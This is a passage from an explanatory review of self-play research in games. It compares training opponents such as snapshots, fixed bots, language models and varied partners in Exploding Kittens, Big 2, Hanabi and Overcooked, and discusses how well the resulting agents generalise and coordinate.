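*Alpha-Kitten* comes closest to changing a single setting. Its agents play Exploding Kittens, a two-player game in which whoever draws the one Exploding Kitten in the deck loses unless they hold a Defuse card. Neither player sees the other's hand. The study trained agents with five recipes. Two of them, A and A-plus, differ only in how often the learner played opponents other than copies of itself. Both used the same network design, 1.25 million league games and an opponent pool with the same 30 fixed opponents, including a player that moves at random, a rule-based bot and agents trained by other algorithms. Every 10,000 games, a snapshot of the learner joined the pool.

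In A-plus, 40% of opponent draws were limited to the 30 fixed opponents. The other draws, and all the draws in A, used prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) on the whole pool. By the last tenth of training, fixed opponents made up 58% to 60% of A-plus's games, so roughly 30% of its unrestricted draws must have produced one. Recipe A ran before the software logged this figure, but if its draws behaved the same way, the 40% restriction about doubled the learner's exposure to fixed opponents.

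Twenty agents from the five recipes reached a final playoff, five of them from A and three from A-plus. Each agent also played 200 games against each of two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The language models received the same information as the agents, but as text, and chose from the same list of legal moves.

| | Recipe A | Recipe A-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Language models' win rate against the agents | 14.8% | 7.3% |
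| Agents' win rate against the random player | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Agents' win rate against the rule-based bot | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Agents' average place among the 20 | 14.0 | 17.7 |

The A-plus agents did better against every outsider than agents trained with the other four recipes, but they finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff. Only the language models were new opponents, because the training pool already included the random player and the rule-based bot. *Alpha-Kitten* suggests that agents learn to beat strong players with similar habits when they mostly play their own snapshots, and learn to handle unfamiliar play when they keep meeting outsiders.

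The language models were weak players, though. Qwen won 50% of its games against the random player, and Gemma won 66%. They also rarely used the game's strongest move, which passes an attack back to the opponent with two extra turns. It made up 31.9% of the trained agents' attacks, but only 0.6% of Qwen's and 3.7% of Gemma's. A-plus's agents may therefore have learned to punish weak play without becoming harder to beat.

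Rock-paper-scissors shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent plays 40% of its training games against an opponent who always chooses rock, and the rest against opponents who mix the three moves evenly. Always playing paper averages 0.4 per game and the even mixture averages 0, so training favours paper. The agent then does better against any outsider who overuses rock, but a rival who switches to scissors beats it every time. Exploding Kittens is a far less extreme case. Nobody has trained new opponents against the agents from A and A-plus to see which are easier to exploit.

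The other recipes also complicate the explanation. Recipe D's only fixed opponent was the random player, which it faced in about 3% of its games by the end. Yet the language models did slightly worse against D's agents (12.4%) than against A's. The playoff champion, which beat all 19 rivals, came from a recipe whose fixed opponents all used a single algorithm. It held the language models to 7.8%, statistically tied with the A-plus agents' result. Doing well against the language models therefore didn't require an agent to be weaker against its playoff rivals.

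The gap between 14.8% and 7.3% is too large to be luck in the individual games, but it may be luck in training, because each recipe used one random seed and the three A-plus agents are snapshots of a single run. The study tried only one minimum share of outsiders, so we don't know whether 20% would have given most of the benefit or 60% would have given more. All the agents trained only as the first player, who has an advantage, but played half their test games as the second.

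### The best agent depends on the count

*Alpha-Kitten* also ranked its agents by games won, using a Bradley–Terry fit, and by the number of opponents each agent beat. In a tournament of 50 agents, the final agent from recipe A came first by games won but eighth by opponents beaten.

| | Final agent from recipe A | Later playoff champion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all games won | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Opponents beaten, out of 49 | 38 | 47 |
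| Win rate against its easiest opponent | 76% | 70% |
| Win rate against its hardest opponent | 37% | 49% |

In the playoff, which had four times as many games per pair, the agent from recipe A lost to 11 of its 19 rivals but still came second by games won, because it won its good match-ups by large margins.

Among the top 20 agents in the larger tournament, 15% of all possible trios formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if coin flips had decided every match. Some of the cycles may be noise, because many match-ups were nearly even and each pair played only 500 games. But in 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won by a statistically clear margin. If the ratings had put every pair in the right order, chance would have produced about five such pairs at most.

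An agent's rank in the playoff didn't predict how well it did against the language models. The correlation was −0.12 when the agents were ranked by opponents beaten and −0.28 when they were ranked by rating, and with 20 agents neither differs clearly from zero. These agents were the survivors of 100 snapshots, so a rating may still separate beginners from experts even if it is a poor predictor of which expert copes best with an outsider.

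### When the current self is the better opponent

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* compared training opponents using much less compute. In Big 2, four players start with 13 cards each and race to get rid of them. The study trained the same network for 320,000 games under three conditions, and each run took 7 to 13 hours on a laptop. In the first condition, the current policy controlled all four players. In the second, the learner's opponents came from a mixture of the current policy and up to 20 saved snapshots. In the third, all three opponents were copies of Smart, a rule-based player designed to keep useful card combinations together.

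Each trained agent then played 1,000 games against three copies of each test opponent. An agent no better than its opponents would win 25% of games. The table shows the results for PPO, the stronger of the two learning algorithms in this comparison.

| Training opponents | Wins against random players | Wins against players who use their weakest cards first | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
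| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Current policy and snapshots | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The agent that trained only against Smart did worst even against Smart. With enough training it should have found a best response, but it apparently saw too narrow a range of positions to learn efficiently. According to the study, the snapshots added variety that might help in a longer run, but they also seem to have used up games on mistakes the learner could already exploit.

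The current policy's advantage over the snapshot pool is small. The gap of 2.9 percentage points against Smart could easily be luck in 1,000 games, and the study used only one training seed per condition. But the current policy also did better than the pool against the other two test opponents, and against all three with the second algorithm.

The comparison also isn't quite fair, because pure self-play could supply up to four times as much training data from the same number of games. When the current policy controlled all four players, the program learned from every player's moves. When snapshots controlled some of the players, it learned only from the current policy's moves. The extra data is a real advantage when the number of games is fixed, but it doesn't show whether current opponents are better to learn from.

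*ShuttleArena* uses both kinds of opponent in turn to try to get the benefits of each. Its badminton agent first trains mainly against recent snapshots. After 3 million steps, when progress tends to level off, most opponents come from a broader range of its past snapshots. The agent also plays a few rule-based opponents throughout training to keep its basic play sound.

### Old snapshots in a cyclic game

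Big 2 rewards general skill, so a beginner can get better against almost every opponent. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* used a game with much less general skill to learn. Two players play ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, each remembering the last three rounds, and the higher total score wins. The researchers trained the same type of agent by several methods for 12,800 games each, saved 100 snapshots per run, and played every snapshot against all the others from the same run.

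| Training opponents | Results against the run's own snapshots |
|---|---|
| Latest policy only | Beats the version just before it, but wins and losses against older ones alternate |
| Second half of the history | Beats most of its pool, but loses to snapshots just outside it |
| Whole history, equal weights | Beats most earlier snapshots |
| Whole history, favouring recent snapshots | Cycles much like the latest policy |
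| Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) | Later snapshots lose to a group from earlier in the run |

The two whole-history methods differ only in their weights. With equal weights, the oldest snapshots play the most games over a whole run because they have been in the pool longest. The researchers worried that this would tie the agent to poor early opponents, so they designed the second method to correct for it, but the correction brought the cycling back. In this game, the extra practice against old strategies apparently kept the agent from forgetting them.

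The researchers also compared each run's best mixture of all its snapshots. By this measure, training against only the latest policy did as well as the other methods or better. That run had quickly cycled through rock, paper and scissors, and a mixture of those is enough for an equilibrium. So the run looks poor when judged by its final agent alone, even though the best mixture of its snapshots is as good as any other run's.

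These results come from one run per method, which the researchers call representative, and from only 30 games per pair of snapshots. They also depend on tuning. In the PSRO run, a new policy had to win 72% of 50 games to enter the pool. With a threshold of 60% of 30 games, the pool grew to 332 policies and training took more than two days. At 85% of 30 games, no new policy qualified. Two runs with the same learner and nominally the same method can therefore train against very different opponents.

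### The weakest sibling

Agents from one training run can rank differently against an outside opponent than against each other. In *BRExIt*, the earliest of the three Connect Four snapshots, saved after 200,000 games, lost consistently to the later two but was the hardest for tree search to beat. The search program, which evaluates moves by playing out random continuations, needed 95 rounds of search per move to win 80% of its games against the earliest snapshot, compared with 79 against each of the later ones. The researchers therefore labelled the earliest snapshot "strong" and the last one "weak" in their main experiments.

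They suspect that the early snapshot's very random play disrupted a program that searched only a short way ahead. If so, the snapshot's advantage might disappear against deeper search. Connect Four is fairly transitive, so the order can change like this even in a game less cyclic than rock-paper-scissors.

### Language models as players

Researchers have begun to run similar comparisons with language models, which can play games by reading a description of the position and writing their moves. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared self-play with training against fixed opponents, using a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and the game of Kuhn poker. In self-play, one network played both sides and learned from both. The researchers measured each trained model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

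| Training opponent | Average test score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 34.0 |
| Itself | 43.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 29.6 |

Performance collapsed when the model trained against a random player. The model trained against Gemini raised its win rate against Gemini from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model's win rate stayed near 51% against a version of itself from 16 updates earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the first model had learned to exploit patterns in Gemini's play, while the second kept facing an opponent of similar strength.

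The win rates alone don't show that the choice of opponent mattered, because a model that was simply getting better at poker would also win more often against Gemini, and self-play keeps the win rate near half whether or not the model improves. The test scores are better evidence, but they measure whether skills carry over to other kinds of problem. A model could improve on mathematics questions and still be easy to exploit at poker.

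*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested a language model against several opponents after self-play. The model played 50-round matches against a frozen copy of itself, as both seeker and hider, then learned from the recorded matches. After this training, it beat a simple rule-based player by about 27 points per match and roughly broke even with a stronger program, but lost to the language model GPT-5.4 by about 11 points. Performance did not improve steadily across six versions saved during training.

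A later experiment in the same study replaced the frozen copy before each of three rounds of training. When the model played itself, the seeker's winning margin grew from 6.8 points to 17. Because the game is zero-sum, the margin can't show whether the seeker improved or the hider got worse. Matches against other opponents can show which happened.

### When the outsider is a partner

In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same reward, so no player benefits from exploiting another's mistakes. Self-play can still produce agents that fail with an unfamiliar partner, because two copies of the same agent can develop a convention that no other player has learned.

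*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without talking. If they pick the same lever, both get its points, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9.

| Lever the agent learns to pull | Average reward with a copy of itself | Average reward with a separately trained agent |
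|---|---|---|
| One of the nine that pay 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| The one that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better-paying levers, because its partner is a copy of itself and always picks the same one. A separately trained agent has only a one in nine chance of having settled on that lever. The lever that pays 0.9 is the only one both agents can identify without prior agreement.

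Other-play changes the partner so that training leads to this choice. In each game, the program randomly relabels everything that the rules treat as interchangeable, and it does so differently for each player. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where J is the average reward, π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, and φ is a random relabelling. If an agent always pulls lever 3, its relabelled partner might pull any of the nine, so the convention stops paying.

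Hu and colleagues tested this on Hanabi, a card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. Players share a limited supply of hints to help each other play cards in order, and can score at most 25 points. The rules treat all colours alike, so other-play shuffles the colours. For each method, the researchers trained 12 agents with different random starts and network designs. They scored each agent with its training partner and then with the other 11 agents. The second test is called cross-play.

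| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting its own cards | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, also predicting its own cards | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods have nearly equal scores in the middle column, but their cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted at a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second. Training agents to predict whether their own cards were playable also helped a lot, so changing the partner is not the only way to discourage secret codes.

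Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The two agents came from different projects, so they differed in more than their training partners. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random start, but that good score didn't carry over to games with people.

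Other-play needs somebody to specify which parts of the game are interchangeable. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, instead train against a pool of varied partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, and save each one at the start, halfway to its final score, and at the end.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to work well with all of them.

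Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, and old snapshots differ in skill. The researchers tested the method in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where two players prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. They changed only the partners and kept the learning algorithm and network the same. The table shows average deliveries per game, over five training seeds, with partners the agent had not played with before.

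| Test partner | All three snapshots of each partner | Final snapshots only |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to imitate people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Held-out self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

When the partner was the human-like model, removing the old snapshots cut deliveries by more than half. Varying the partners' network designs made up for some of this loss but didn't help when the old snapshots were included. In an online study with 114 people, fictitious co-play also scored higher than self-play, training a population together, and training with a human-like model, and people preferred it as a partner. The old snapshots required no extra training, but the 32 separate runs did, so the comparison with plain self-play doesn't hold total computing equal.

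The pool can still leave out preferences that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup earns rewards faster than tomato soup, so every self-play partner learns to cook onions. An agent trained with those partners spoils the soup of a person who prefers tomatoes. More random starts would not help, because the reward pushes every run towards onions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the kitchens and the partners, which exposes the agent to unfamiliar situations and habits.

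### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from the training budget. Early in training, an agent makes many mistakes that a copy of itself can punish, and fixing them helps against almost every opponent. At that stage, it learns less from playing old snapshots or weak bots than from playing its copy. Later, more of its remaining mistakes are ones that its copies share or no longer punish, so it can learn more from other opponents. This explanation fits the short Big 2 runs and *ShuttleArena*'s change of opponents after 3 million steps. But the Big 2 study didn't extend its runs to see whether the order reversed, and *Alpha-Kitten* didn't compare A and A-plus at several budgets.

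In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees an expected payoff of at least the value of the game against any opponent, including one that learned a different equilibrium. Cooperative games have no such guarantee. Choosing one of the nine higher-reward levers earns the full reward if the partner chooses the same lever, and nothing otherwise.

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) extends the protection to some games with more players. The protection is strongest when the game is close to a set of separate two-player contests, each with a fixed total to divide. A tiny version of Hanabi is far from this. The researchers ran counterfactual regret minimisation, a method common in poker, on it 30 separate times, and strategies from runs with different conventions failed to coordinate. The method needs no neural network, so the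 failure came from the game and from training each strategy only with itself.

The value of an old snapshot also depends on whom the agent will play with or against. In Big 2, weak snapshots were mostly opponents the learner could already beat. In Overcooked, early snapshots stood in for inexperienced partners, and an agent trained without such partners made only one delivery per game when paired with an untrained agent. The advantage with untrained partners arose partly because the pool contained similar untrained agents. The same applies to A-plus's results against the random player. The human-like model and the two language models were less familiar, so they are better tests of whether the training carried over.

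A test opponent can be new to an agent and still resemble its training partners, as with the Hanabi agents that differed only in their random start. Models that imitate people are a closer substitute for a human partner, and *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly use them because tests with people are expensive. It also checks which individual conventions such a model preserves. A model can match people's average behaviour but lack the habit that makes an agent fail with a real person.
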